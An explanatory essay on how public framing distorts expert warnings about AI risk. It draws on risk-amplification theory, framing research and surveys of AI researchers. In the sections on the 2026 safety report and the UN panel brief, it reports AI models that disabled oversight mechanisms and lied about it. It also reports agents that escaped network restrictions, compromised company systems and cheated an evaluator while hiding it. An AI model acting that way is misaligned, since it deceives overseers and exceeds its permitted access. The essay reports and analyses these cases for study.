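# How Public Framing Distorts Expert Warnings About AI Risk and Shapes Policy

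## Expert warnings, frames and policy: the basic ideas

Many of the people who build, test and study artificial intelligence (AI) warn that it could do serious harm. Their warnings range from fraud and cyberattacks, which already happen, to the possibility that people will lose control of AI systems altogether. Few legislators read these warnings in the original. They get them from news stories, social media clips, lobbyists' briefings and speeches by colleagues who have read the news, and everyone who passes a warning on shortens it and decides which part to stress. Risk researchers proposed a general theory of this process, the social amplification of risk framework, in 1988.

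### The five parts of a warning

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science of AI risk, at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. Over 100 experts contributed to the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026. The edition's section on "loss of control" is a good example of careful expert language, because the writers qualify nearly every claim. The warning consists of an outcome, a probability, a set of conditions, a time frame and a degree of confidence.

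In this outcome, one or more AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. The scenarios vary in severity, and some experts take seriously the possibility of human extinction. Bengio and colleagues give no numerical probability. They report that some experts find such scenarios implausible, either because they expect AI never to acquire the necessary abilities or because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. Others think the scenarios are likely enough to deserve attention, given how bad the result would be.

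Three conditions would have to hold together. AI systems would need sufficient capabilities, such as the ability to conceal their behaviour from monitors, carry out long plans and resist shutdown. They would also have to be inclined to use these capabilities harmfully, either because someone instructs them to or because they are "misaligned", meaning that their goals conflict with what their developers or users intend. And people would have to deploy them with enough access and permissions to do damage, for example inside an energy grid or a cloud computing platform.

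Based on evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control and that it was uncertain when later systems might have them.

Confidence is easy to mix up with probability. A forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 30 percent after studying decades of records and a passer-by who guesses 30 percent give the same probability, but the forecaster has much better evidence for it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge low confidence about whether today's AI behaviours would grow into loss of control, writing that the evidence cannot yet settle the question. In one laboratory study, for instance, models instructed to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about having done so. But the mechanisms were simulated, and models that behave this way in laboratories typically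 fail in basic ways or reveal what they are doing.

The warning's probability, conditions, time frame and confidence are its *hedges*. They contain much of its content, though in everyday speech a hedge is a way of avoiding commitment. For example, a law could target the three conditions, since a government can limit which systems may run an energy grid. Cutting the conditions from the warning removes the part that a legislator could use.

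People who dismiss warnings like this one tend to see them as either promotion or exaggerated fear. In a *hype reading*, they believe the industry is talking up the danger of its product to advertise the product's power. In a *panic reading*, they believe the fear is exaggerated. The table sets the February passage beside a version of each reading. The versions in the two right-hand columns are illustrations, not quotations.

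| Part | The passage itself | Hype reading (illustration) | Panic reading (illustration) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | AI systems operate outside anyone's control; regaining it is extremely costly or impossible | "Our product is so powerful that we can barely hold it" | "The machines will kill us all" |
| Probability | No figure; experts disagree widely | Beside the point, since the aim is to impress investors | Certain |
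| Conditions | Capability, propensity and opportunity must all be present | None: the power of the product is the whole message | None: disaster comes whatever anyone does |
| Time frame | Not with the systems of 2025; after that, unknown | Soon, so invest now | Any day now |
| Confidence | Low; the writers list the gaps in the evidence | A pose | Total, on no evidence |

One reading attributes the warning to greed and the other to fright, but in this form both rely on the same shortened text. A person who rejects the table's version of the warning has rejected something that Bengio and colleagues did not write.

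A *distortion* is a difference between what an expert said and what someone reports them as saying. A *caricature* is a distortion that keeps the most striking claim and drops the hedges. "Scientists say AI will wipe out humanity" would be a caricature of the February passage.

Most real distortions are probably milder than that. Between May and July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision) got round network restrictions during cybersecurity training and tests at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. They compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and of those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and no person directed the individual steps. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up, covered the incident in a brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*.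 The press release announcing the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), states that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". It also states that the panel does not predict severe loss of control, and does not take that uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable.

*Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026), published the same day by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, takes nearly all of its text from the press release but omits the panel's caveat that it was not making a forecast. Still, the story does not predict disaster. The strong word in its headline, "unraveling," was the panel's own, and the story keeps the panel's more ordinary lesson that OpenAI's agents got as far as they did partly because of neglected cybersecurity basics.

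### Frames

A warning's meaning can also change even when all its hedges are kept. The communication scholar Robert Entman gave the standard account in *Framing* (1993). To frame an issue is to select some aspects of it and make them more noticeable, in a way that promotes a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. A *frame* is the resulting way of presenting the issue, and what it leaves out can matter as much as what it includes. Entman's example is American news during the Cold War, when reporters presented civil wars abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral fault and American support for the other side as the remedy.

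Framing can change people's choices without any false statement. Entman cites an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. The safer programme was chosen by 72 percent when the researchers described it as saving 200 people, but by only 22 percent when they described it as one under which 400 people would die.

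The UN panel frames the OpenAI incident mainly as a problem of misaligned agents, and identifies one cause as training methods that can lead agents to adopt goals nobody gave them. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, frame it as a company's failure at secure design and oversight. They trace the failure to the incentives of whoever built and deployed the system, hold those parties responsible, and propose legal liability as the remedy. They also object to the panel's statement that the agents "cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it", because they think such words shift the fault from the firm to the machine.

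Tucker and colleagues do not misquote the panel. They cite its admission that nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely the worst outcomes are, and they quote its passage on civil liability before arguing that it gives liability too small a place. Their article therefore disagrees with the panel and offers a rival frame without distorting the panel's position. They also argue that reports of startling machine behaviour serve to hype the models, so a hype reading can rest on an accurate text as well as on a caricature. The two frames are closer than the article's title suggests, since the panel's press release gives neglected cybersecurity as the "default interpretation" of the incident. The choice between them still has practical consequences, because a legislator who accepts the corporate frame has a reason to write a liability rule, whereas one who accepts the misalignment frame has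 a reason to ask for independent scrutiny of how companies train their agents.

Entman places frames in the mind of the communicator as well as in the text, the audience and the surrounding culture, so expert warnings are already framed before journalists report them. This is one reason to use the word "distortion" in a narrower sense, one that anyone can check by comparing two texts.

### The yardstick for distortion

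Comparing a news story about AI with the real size of the danger can't show whether the story is distorted, because there is no agreed figure for that size. Bengio and colleagues report deep disagreement among experts, and the UN panel, which wrote seven months later and knew about the OpenAI incident, still gave no estimate of the probability or timing of severe loss of control. If the real danger were the standard, a sceptic would call a faithful report of the February warning distorted because it repeats a fear the sceptic thinks groundless, and a worried researcher would say the same of a faithful report of the sceptic's view. The argument about how people retell warnings would become an argument about whether AI is dangerous.

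Measuring a report against what the expert said avoids this, but it has some odd results. An accurate story about a mistaken warning counts as undistorted, while a distorted story can turn out to be true. For example, a newspaper that told its readers in February 2026 that the International AI Safety Report forecast an AI break-in at another company by the summer would have misreported the document, even though the forecast would have proved correct.

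Distortion also has to be measured against one particular statement, because the same expert says different things in different places. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel and chaired the February review, which carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent its chair's views. In Time magazine in September 2026, Bengio described the recent incidents as a "real-world preview" of losing control of AI (*AI Is at a Turning Point*). A week later Bengio gave an interview to the news agency AFP, which RTL Today published as *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026). On 23 September Bengio told the UN Security Council that it faced "an unprecedented threat" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). The AFP headline would distort the February review, whose writers judged that current systems could not bring about loss of control, but it does not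 distort the interview, in which Bengio said that humanity is "losing control". The evidence had changed over the summer, so the difference does not show that Bengio was careless in September.

Expert groups even define the outcome differently. In February, Bengio and colleagues defined loss of control as a state from which recovery is extremely costly or impossible. The UN panel defines it as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, which is a much lower threshold. A journalist who attaches the February definition to the panel's findings tells readers something neither group wrote, even if the article keeps every hedge and quotes everyone accurately.

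It is sometimes unclear whether coverage overstates what experts said. A picture caption in the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report* describes AI systems as "hard to control". That is too strong given the February judgement that current systems cannot cause loss of control, but it is a fair summary of a passage about training, where Bengio and colleagues write that developers cannot fully predict or control how a model will behave.

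### Who counts as an expert

Most technical warnings about AI come from academic researchers, staff of the companies that build it, and outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities. The February review drew on all three groups. Its writers included people from universities and from the evaluator Apollo Research, its secretariat was based partly in the British government's AI Security Institute, and its reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

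The boundary matters because the groups differ in what they know and what they stand to gain. Company staff can see unreleased models and internal incidents that university researchers hear about months later, if at all. Staff also often have a financial interest in their employer's success, which gives critics some reason to read their warnings as hype. Critics have much less reason to do so when the speaker is a professor who owns no shares. Evaluators fall in between, because they work outside the firms but often depend on them for access. Someone who wants to dismiss AI warnings can therefore present company executives as the typical expert, while someone who wants to defend the warnings can present academics that way.

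Who counts as an expert also determines what "experts think". Researchers' opinions vary widely, so a small group of people who work on AI safety will yield a more alarmed consensus than a broad sample of the field. Tucker and colleagues make a related complaint about the UN panel, whose structure they call opaque. A journalist who writes "experts warn" has usually chosen whom to count without telling the reader, and two accurate stories can give opposite impressions of expert opinion because their writers interviewed different people.

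### From warning to law

Even a warning that arrives undistorted may change nothing. The political scientist John Kingdon explained why in 1984, in what scholars call the multiple streams framework. It grew out of an earlier view of organisations as "collections of choices looking for problems" (quoted in Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, 2026). Kingdon described three largely independent streams in politics: problems competing for attention, solutions that specialists have developed, often well in advance, and the political circumstances of the moment. A *policy window* is a short period in which the three coincide, so that people are paying attention to a problem, a workable proposal is ready, and politicians have both the motive and the chance to adopt it. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that most windows close before any major change happens, often because attention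 has shifted elsewhere.

Researchers have applied the theory in hundreds of studies, but DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis concede in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* that critics complain these studies use its terms loosely and inconsistently. Kingdon built the theory to explain how an issue gets onto the agenda, and others only later extended it to the passing of laws. It is also easy to look back at any law and declare that a window was open. The theory is more useful for showing where a distorted warning could matter. A caricature might win a problem attention that a hedged statement would never get, or it might make the problem look silly. A frame might favour one ready proposal over another. A deadline that no expert set might open a window too early and leave people tired of warnings when the next one comes.

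Two separate claims need evidence. The first is that retelling distorts expert warnings about AI, and in particular that hedges go missing more often than ordinary shortening would explain. Researchers can test this by comparing texts. The second is that this distortion changes policy, meaning that legislators passed, weakened or dropped some measure because of how the warning reached them, and would have acted differently on the original. The second claim could be false even if the first is true, and it is much harder to establish because lobbying, elections and real incidents influence the same legislators at the same time.

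## The social amplification of risk framework and its critics

In 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down and released some radioactive gas. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) judged that the release was unlikely to kill anyone. Yet few accidents in American history had cost society as much. The accident devastated the company that ran the plant, brought stricter regulation for the whole industry, hardened public opposition to nuclear power and reduced the operation of reactors around the world.

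Indoor radon is the opposite case. It is a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground into houses, where people may breathe it for years. Kasperson and colleagues listed it, along with smoking and driving without a seat belt, among the well-documented hazards that the public took little interest in. A news item from the 1980s put its toll at 5,000 to 20,000 lung cancer deaths a year in the United States. *Incorporating Structural Models Into Research on the Social Amplification of Risk* (Burns, Slovic and colleagues, 1993) used that item and 107 others as test material.

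Risk analysts at the time could not explain either case. They usually defined a risk as the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousand deaths counted the same as one certain death. By that measure, Three Mile Island was minor and radon was serious. Psychologists had shown that people also care about whether they chose a risk, whether they can influence it, how familiar it is and whether it could become catastrophic. Anthropologists and students of political controversy had other explanations, and the schools tended to treat one another as rivals. Kasperson and colleagues proposed a single framework to combine these approaches. They called the strengthening of a risk signal *amplification*, its weakening *attenuation*, and the whole process the "social amplification of risk".

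### Stations and steps

The framework borrows its model from communication theory. A source sends out signals (pieces of information about a hazard), and a transmitter passes them on to a receiver. Every transmitter strengthens some signals, weakens others, adds a few and drops a few, and so becomes a new source. A reporter can therefore change a message twice, once when interpreting it and again when writing it up.

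One message can carry several kinds of meaning. "The plant emits this many milligrams a day" is a fact, "the emissions threaten health" is an inference, and "the emissions exceed the allowable level" is an evaluation. A phrase like "big business" is a symbol, and Kasperson and colleagues suspected that adding or deleting symbols was the most powerful single way to change a message. People also judge a message by its supposed source, and are more inclined to believe a group of Nobel laureates than a press release from the nuclear industry.

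An *amplification station* is a person or institution that receives a signal, alters it and passes it on. Kasperson and colleagues' list of stations begins with the scientist who carries out and communicates the risk assessment. It also includes the institutions that manage risks, the news media, activist organisations, opinion leaders, networks of friends and colleagues, and public agencies.

Their example is ethylene dibromide, a chemical that farmers and grain companies used as a fumigant. In 1984, amid public alarm about contaminated food and water, the US Environmental Protection Agency concentrated on those two routes of exposure, although it knew that fumes from leaded petrol were also a significant source. Even if newspapers had reported the agency's findings word for word, the public would have heard nothing about petrol. A test for distortion that compares news stories with expert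 statements cannot detect this kind of omission.

Kasperson and colleagues hypothesised seven steps inside each station. Imagine a legislator who receives a briefing on the warning about loss of control in the International AI Safety Report 2026:

1. The legislator filters, since nobody can attend to every briefing.
2. Decoding comes next: does "loss of control" mean a software fault, or machines that nobody can stop?
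3. The legislator draws inferences, often by mental shortcuts.
4. Values enter, such as a view on how far government should restrain companies.
5. Colleagues and party allies help the legislator to interpret the warning and decide whether it is sound.
6. An intention forms, either to tolerate the risk or to act against it.
7. The legislator acts, alone or with others, or lets the matter drop.

A hedge can disappear at any of the early steps, but outsiders usually see only the last step, so it is hard to show afterwards that losing the hedge changed a vote.

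### What makes a signal grow

Few people experience most hazards directly, so Kasperson and colleagues looked for features of information that would strengthen a signal. They named four.

Heavy coverage of a hazard can amplify perceived risk whether or not the information is accurate. Repeated stories draw attention to one hazard and away from others, and they remind people of earlier accidents. Balanced coverage may not help much, because it is unclear whether reassurance can cancel out a frightening message. The physicist Alvin Weinberg described this as the difficulty of "unscaring" people.

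The second feature is dispute. When experts argue in public, people become less sure that anyone understands the hazard, and they trust official spokespersons less. If they already fear the hazard, their concern will probably grow. Even careful reporting may therefore not calm the debate over AI, because an accurate account of the experts' disagreement could itself raise alarm.

The third is dramatisation. During the Three Mile Island accident, a report circulated that a hydrogen bubble could explode within two days and blow the head off the reactor, which increased fear near the plant and around the world. The last is symbolic connotation. Nuclear energy brings to mind mushroom clouds, while solar power brings to mind warmth and comfort.

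How people respond to the information is a second stage of amplification, for which Kasperson and colleagues proposed four mechanisms. One is that people use mental shortcuts and personal values to cope with more risks than they could ever study, which leads to some errors. Another is group membership, because a risk that becomes an issue between political camps attracts ideological interpretations that are then hard to change with new evidence.

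They called the third mechanism *signal value*, meaning what an event leads people to expect next. A train wreck that kills many people may cause little disturbance beyond the victims' families and friends, because everyone thinks they understand trains. A small accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory can cause great concern if people take it to mean that nobody is in control. A regulator who tries to help by saying that a contaminant poses a very low risk compared with other risks may instead convince people that the managers do not care who gets hurt. When a regulator or company official resigns on grounds of conscience, people may conclude that those who remain are concealing the danger.

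The last mechanism is stigma. Places such as Love Canal, a New York neighbourhood built beside a chemical dump, acquire a bad name, and people avoid them.

These responses have consequences beyond the direct harm. Kasperson and colleagues compared those consequences to the ripples from a stone dropped into a pond. A *ripple effect* may be a new regulation, a fall in property prices, higher insurance costs or distrust of a different technology. When Switzerland recalled 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, rival French producers were pleased at first, but then worldwide consumption of the cheese, including theirs, fell by more than a quarter. Ripples can also change the physical danger. After Three Mile Island, operators worldwide shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although shutting down and starting up are by far the riskiest phases of operation.

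### The early tests

Renn, Burns, Slovic, the Kaspersons and others soon tried to measure some of the effects the framework describes. *Social amplification of risk*, an early report on media and public response, covers 128 hazard events and concludes that amplification substantially shapes their social and economic impacts, in ways that seem to depend systematically on the kind of risk.

Burns and colleagues chose 108 events, nearly all from North America between 1976 and 1987, through the *New York Times* index. Three scientists rated the physical consequences of each event. The researchers counted follow-up news stories and measured how long coverage lasted. Students at the University of Oregon read a very short version of each story and rated how competently people were managing the hazard, how much future danger it implied and how willing they would be to act. A panel of twelve specialists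 in risk analysis, journalism, law and politics then rated each event's political and economic impact.

Coverage and public response turned out to be the strongest direct influences on impact. With the other factors held constant, an event one standard deviation above average in coverage was, on average, 0.32 standard deviations above average in impact. For public response the figure was 0.50. The scale of an event, meaning how many people and how large an area it exposed to harm, had no direct link to impact in the model but worked through three indirect paths:

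- through news coverage: 0.35 × 0.32 = 0.11
- through public response: 0.44 × 0.50 = 0.22
- through perceived future risk, and from there through public response: 0.66 × 0.24 × 0.50 = 0.08

These add up to 0.41, but the number of casualties had no significant direct effect on public response, and perceived incompetence mattered more for an event's impact than casualties did. On a scale from 0 to 8, the students' willingness to act averaged 1.15 for a road collision that killed five people and 5.08 for a report of ethylene dibromide in flour and pancake mixes.

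The fit was good, with coverage, public response, casualties and property damage accounting for about 62 percent of the variation in impact. A repeat with new students and a new panel supported the same conclusions, though many of the individual coefficients changed. But the test is weaker than the numbers make it look. Students stated intentions, which may differ from what the general public would do, and "impact" was itself a panel's judgement. Burns and colleagues also could not examine whether coverage changes what people think, because for many students the survey may have been their only exposure to the event. (Frewer, Miles and Marsh later looked at that link for genetically modified food.)

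Another difficulty for anyone interested in policy is that a follow-up story may well be about the new law or the congressional hearing, so some of the coverage may result from the political impact it is supposed to explain.

### Availability cascades

The volume of information about a risk affects how people perceive it partly through the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes a self-reinforcing process called an *availability cascade*. As people repeat a belief, it becomes easier to recall and therefore seems more plausible, which leads more people to repeat it.

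People join a cascade for two reasons. In an informational cascade, people who know little about a subject adopt a belief because others seem to hold it. In a reputational cascade, people go along in public, whatever they privately think, to win approval or avoid disapproval. The two usually reinforce each other. A cascade can also stay within one region or circle of activists, so two groups can become certain of opposite things.

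Kuran and Sunstein insist that joining an informational cascade is not irrational. A small example, in the style of the economic models they draw on, shows why. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false. People speak in turn, and each has privately checked the claim using a method that is right two times in three. Each person announces whichever answer seems more likely, given their own check and the earlier announcements, and tosses a coin if the evidence is even.

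If the first two people both say "true", the third should also say "true", even if their own check came out "false". The two announcements favour "true" by odds of 5 to 2, while a single contrary check favours "false" by only 2 to 1. Everyone after that is in the same position, so private checks no longer affect what people say. The first two speakers start a cascade on the right answer with probability 5/9 and on the wrong one with probability 2/9. Otherwise they disagree, their announcements cancel out, and the third person is in the same position as the first. In the long run the crowd is right five times in seven, or about 71 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for one person acting alone.

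A cascade is more likely to carry a true claim than a false one if the people who start it judge better than chance. But a thousand people repeating a claim may provide hardly more evidence than one or two. It is a mistake to believe or reject an AI warning because everyone is repeating it, and calling the warning a panic does not refute it.

Cascades often have organisers. Kuran and Sunstein call them availability entrepreneurs: activists, officials, companies or journalists who draw attention to striking cases to advance an agenda, selfish or otherwise. Environmental groups did this with Love Canal and Three Mile Island, and companies that wanted to limit lawsuits did it with unusually large damages awards. Kuran and Sunstein think such campaigns often do good by overcoming public apathy about neglected problems. Their list of cascades includes the struggle for black civil rights and the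 campaigns against smoking, which kills people.

Their main cases are nevertheless scares that they think produced bad regulation, and they proposed protecting civil servants from sudden public demands and creating a public database of scientific information about risks. In *Fear of Democracy*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) objected to Sunstein's approach because expert cost-benefit analysis overlooks that a decision about risk also endorses one contested cultural vision over another. Slovic had co-written the 1988 framework.

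### Is there a true level to amplify?

*Risk Analysis* published two critical commentaries in the same issue as the framework. In the title of one, Arie Rip asked whether anyone should counteract social amplification. Busby and Onggo (2012), in *Managing the social amplification of risk*, connect Rip's argument to the danger that risk managers will concentrate on correcting the public's view when the mistake may lie in the expert assessment. In the other, *Muddling Through Metaphors to Maturity* (1988), Rayner objected, as Busby and Onggo summarise it, that "amplification" implies an accurate level of risk outside society, which society then turns up. That is hard to accept where experts are lacking or disagree. Rayner also complained that the framework mixed the metaphors of the electronic signal and the stone in the pond.

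Kasperson and colleagues had tried to head off the first complaint by writing that there is no such thing as a "true" risk and a "distorted" one, because people's responses help determine how large a risk is. Three Mile Island had real costs beyond radiation deaths, so an analyst who counted only those deaths had underestimated the event. On this view, amplification can bring a technical assessment closer to the full toll, so it need not be a sign of public hysteria.

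However, the same article introduces the puzzle as one about "relatively minor" risks, and it warns that attenuation can lead to "underestimation and underresponse". Both phrases depend on some idea of the right amount of concern. The puzzle remains if "minor" means only "minor in the experts' assessment", but amplification then becomes a comparison between two groups' views, and nobody can say, within the framework, that the public is wrong to ignore radon. Anyone making that claim has to argue from the medical evidence, as most people would anyway.

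*It was like the Titanic*, a 2019 essay by a risk researcher at Scotland's James Hutton Institute, takes this criticism further. It argues that the framework provides no scale, and no midpoint between too much concern and too little. Researchers can count how often people write "Zika" on Twitter during an outbreak of the virus, but they cannot tell from the count how many mentions would be too many.

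The author also finds the metaphor confused. If ripple effects make amplified risks riskier, attenuated risks can be riskier too, because people fail to act on them. The danger at Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats, went largely unnoticed before the 2017 fire, and it would be perverse to call it smaller for that reason. The practical objection is political. Calling a concern "amplified" stigmatises the people who hold it, and saying that a danger is "going under the radar" is a way of asking for more action. Both moves are common in arguments about AI, and neither is evidence about the danger.

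Bearth and Siegrist (2022), in *The Social Amplification of Risk Framework*, add that the framework suggests somebody knows the right level of concern and deserves the public's trust. They think its metaphors and interlocking factors make it untestable as a model, though still useful for thinking about a particular event.

Bearth and Siegrist apply the framework to the 2011 nuclear disaster at Fukushima, Japan. American newspapers treated the disaster largely as an isolated natural event, while German papers discussed energy alternatives and policy, and Germany sped up its exit from nuclear power. Germany already had a long history of anti-nuclear protest, and Bearth and Siegrist concede that they cannot tell whether the coverage influenced the policy or the other way around. They also report that acceptance of nuclear power fell more because people came to see fewer benefits in it than because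 they saw more risk. Promises of a cheap, clean and easy replacement may have reduced acceptance as much as fear did.

Another answer to Rayner and Rip is to drop the idea of a true level of risk and treat amplification as a judgement that one group makes about another, as Busby and Onggo do. They drew on ten focus groups and 13 interviews about outbreaks of animal diseases that can infect people, such as bird flu. Participants included farmers, officials, virologists, retired people and mothers of young children. Busby and Onggo had expected the lay groups to use authoritative statements to correct their first impressions, but found no evidence of this. Each group held to its own view and explained everyone else's as exaggeration or complacency. One group thought a British bird flu outbreak in 2007 was a serious risk, and attributed the official statement that the risk was very small to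 a conspiracy between industry and government. Some participants accused the media of sensationalism, while virologists thought journalists were playing down the danger out of ignorance.

Busby and Onggo then built a simulation in which a risk manager and a public each correct what they hear for the other's supposed bias. The original framework's processes were enough to polarise the two. Adding mutual suspicion widened the gap considerably, and in more complex versions anxiety stayed high and economic activity low after the outbreak had ended. These results follow from the simulation's assumptions and are not evidence that a real public behaves this way. Still, the behaviour in the focus groups looks very much like the way people read AI warnings as hype or panic.

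### Social media and prediction

The framework dates from a time when most risk news came through newspapers and broadcasting. In *The social amplification of risk framework*, Kasperson, Webler and colleagues (2022) updated it. They added social media platforms to the list of stations, counted influencers among the opinion leaders, and pointed out that ripples can now spread around the world in minutes. They also cut the list of steps from seven to five and changed decoding a signal to "decoding and reframing" it.

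Kasperson, Webler and colleagues raise the harder question of whether amplification is still social when an algorithm decides which posts people see. In the 1988 framework, every station was a person or an institution with its own reasons. Ranking systems promote whatever holds attention, and platforms profit from outrage, so a frightening version of a warning may travel further than a careful one without anybody choosing it. Kasperson and colleagues do not claim to have answered this question, and they say that much of the newer research has measured what spreads without explaining how the spread affects decisions. Wider reach also does not necessarily mean more alarm, since Hopfer and colleagues, whose work they review, found that social media can amplify a risk for one audience while attenuating it for another.

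Some research suggests that hedges don't always weaken a warning. Crespi and Taibi found that German news reports stressing both uncertainty and dramatic consequences raised tourists' perception of earthquake risk in Italy. Fjaeran and Aven suggested deliberately including information about uncertainty to draw attention to neglected risks. A journalist who cuts the uncertainty from an AI warning distorts it, but may leave readers less worried.

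In 1988 Kasperson and colleagues left open whether a full theory would ever predict how the public responds to a new risk. By 2022 they described their framework as "not a predictive theory of social outcomes". They defend it as a way to organize evidence and suggest hypotheses, and point to more than 50 articles on it since 2003. Researchers have also applied it to news about AI.

Their special issue includes a study of the American opioid crisis that shows the framework's limits. Cantor and colleagues found that the framework helped them understand why the public reacted so little before 2011, while the warning signs grew. It did not help them judge whether the later response was appropriate, and they thought economic theory was better suited to explaining economic incentives. That is a serious gap for AI, because the companies that build the systems are also a main source of warnings about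 them.

The 2026 OpenAI incident has several marks of high signal value, including an unfamiliar, poorly understood technology and signs of careless management. One would therefore expect, under the framework, a stronger public reaction than the amount of damage would suggest. But an analyst could use the framework to explain either response from Congress, calling a strict law a ripple effect of amplification and inaction a result of attenuation.

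## Surveys of AI researchers and the public

Anyone can check a claim about what "experts think" of AI risk against surveys of thousands of AI specialists. The best-known come from AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, where Katja Grace has led four surveys, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

### The AI Impacts surveys

The largest survey of AI researchers with published results dates from autumn 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 people who had published in one of six leading AI venues during the previous year. The team wrote to about 20,000 people, and roughly 15 percent replied. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the team paid respondents about 50 dollars each and described the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress", to avoid attracting mainly people who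 worry about catastrophe.

Respondents imagined a world with "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and assigned probabilities totaling 100 percent to long-run outcomes ranging from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". They also received one of three randomly assigned versions of a question about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the table, the median is the middle answer when all answers are ranked by size, and the mean is the average.

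| What respondents gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, supposing high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by future AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

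These answers give much less information than the loss-of-control warning in the International AI Safety Report. They give an outcome and a probability, but only one version of the question has a time frame. The outcome also covers more than extinction. AI Impacts acknowledges that some respondents had other catastrophes in mind, and that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead. A news story that reports a 5 percent chance of human extinction therefore misstates the outcome, even if the number is right.

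In the third row, as in 2022, people asked about extinction from losing control of AI gave higher answers on average than people asked about AI causing extinction by any route. This is odd, because losing control is one of those routes and so can't be more probable than all of them together. Each person saw only one version of the question, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the gap between the means is larger than chance would usually produce in groups of this size. Perhaps describing a route to disaster makes disaster easier to imagine.

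Grace ran the fourth survey in 2024 and described its results as "coming soon" in October 2025, but AI Impacts had posted none on its blog by May 2026. The 2023 answers are still the usual benchmark, though they predate three years of rapid progress. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) compared them in November 2026 with the answers 241 AI models gave to the same question. The models' median was 10 percent, twice the researchers' figure, and their answers varied far less. Someone who asks a chatbot how dangerous AI is may get little idea of how widely the researchers disagree.

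### One survey, several headlines

Suppose that ten researchers answer the extinction question with 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 percent. The numbers are invented, but they give roughly the same summary figures as the real answers. The median is 5 percent. The mean is 164 divided by 10, or 16.4 percent. Four of the ten gave at least 10 percent. All of these headlines would be accurate:

- "Typical AI researcher sees a 1-in-20 risk of catastrophe"
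- "AI researchers put risk of catastrophe at one in six"
- "Four in ten AI researchers see at least a 10 percent risk"
- "Most AI researchers put the risk at 5 percent or less"

The three most worried people account for 140 of the 164 total points. If the person who said 80 had said 20, the mean would fall to 10.4, while the median and the share giving at least 10 percent would not change. If the person who said 10 had said 9, the share would drop from 40 to 30 percent and the mean would hardly move. A legislator who wants a single probability to weigh against the cost of a law has some reason to use the mean, because it takes the alarmed minority into account. But the mean, unlike the median, gives a few extreme answers a lot of influence.

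Between 38 and 51 percent of the survey's respondents, depending on the question, put the chance of human extinction or disempowerment at 10 percent or higher. The 51 percent must come from the question about control, because the median answer to the others was 5 percent. With that median, no more than half of the respondents can have answered 10 or higher. The claim that "half of AI researchers see a 10 percent chance of extinction" is therefore roughly true of one question, which 661 people answered, if the outcome also includes disempowerment.

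Even the trend between 2022 and 2023 depends on the survey question. The mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14 to 9 percent, and the share of researchers giving it at least a 10 percent chance fell from 48 to 38 percent. But the mean answer to the main extinction question rose slightly, from 15.7 to 16.2 percent. A reporter could have used these results to write that researchers had become much less afraid, or that nothing had changed.

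In September 2026, CBS News reported an Anthropic employee's estimate in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). The percentage was not unusual for the field, but the outcome was narrower than the one in the survey.

### What worries researchers most

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London (UCL) asked researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?" rather than asking for probabilities. In June and July 2024, they invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers on the preprint server arXiv to take part, and analysed 4,260 responses from people working in 92 countries. They sorted 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories. Malicious use came first with 10.6 percent, followed by misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and the impact on jobs (7.1). Existential risk came sixteenth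 with 3.4 percent.

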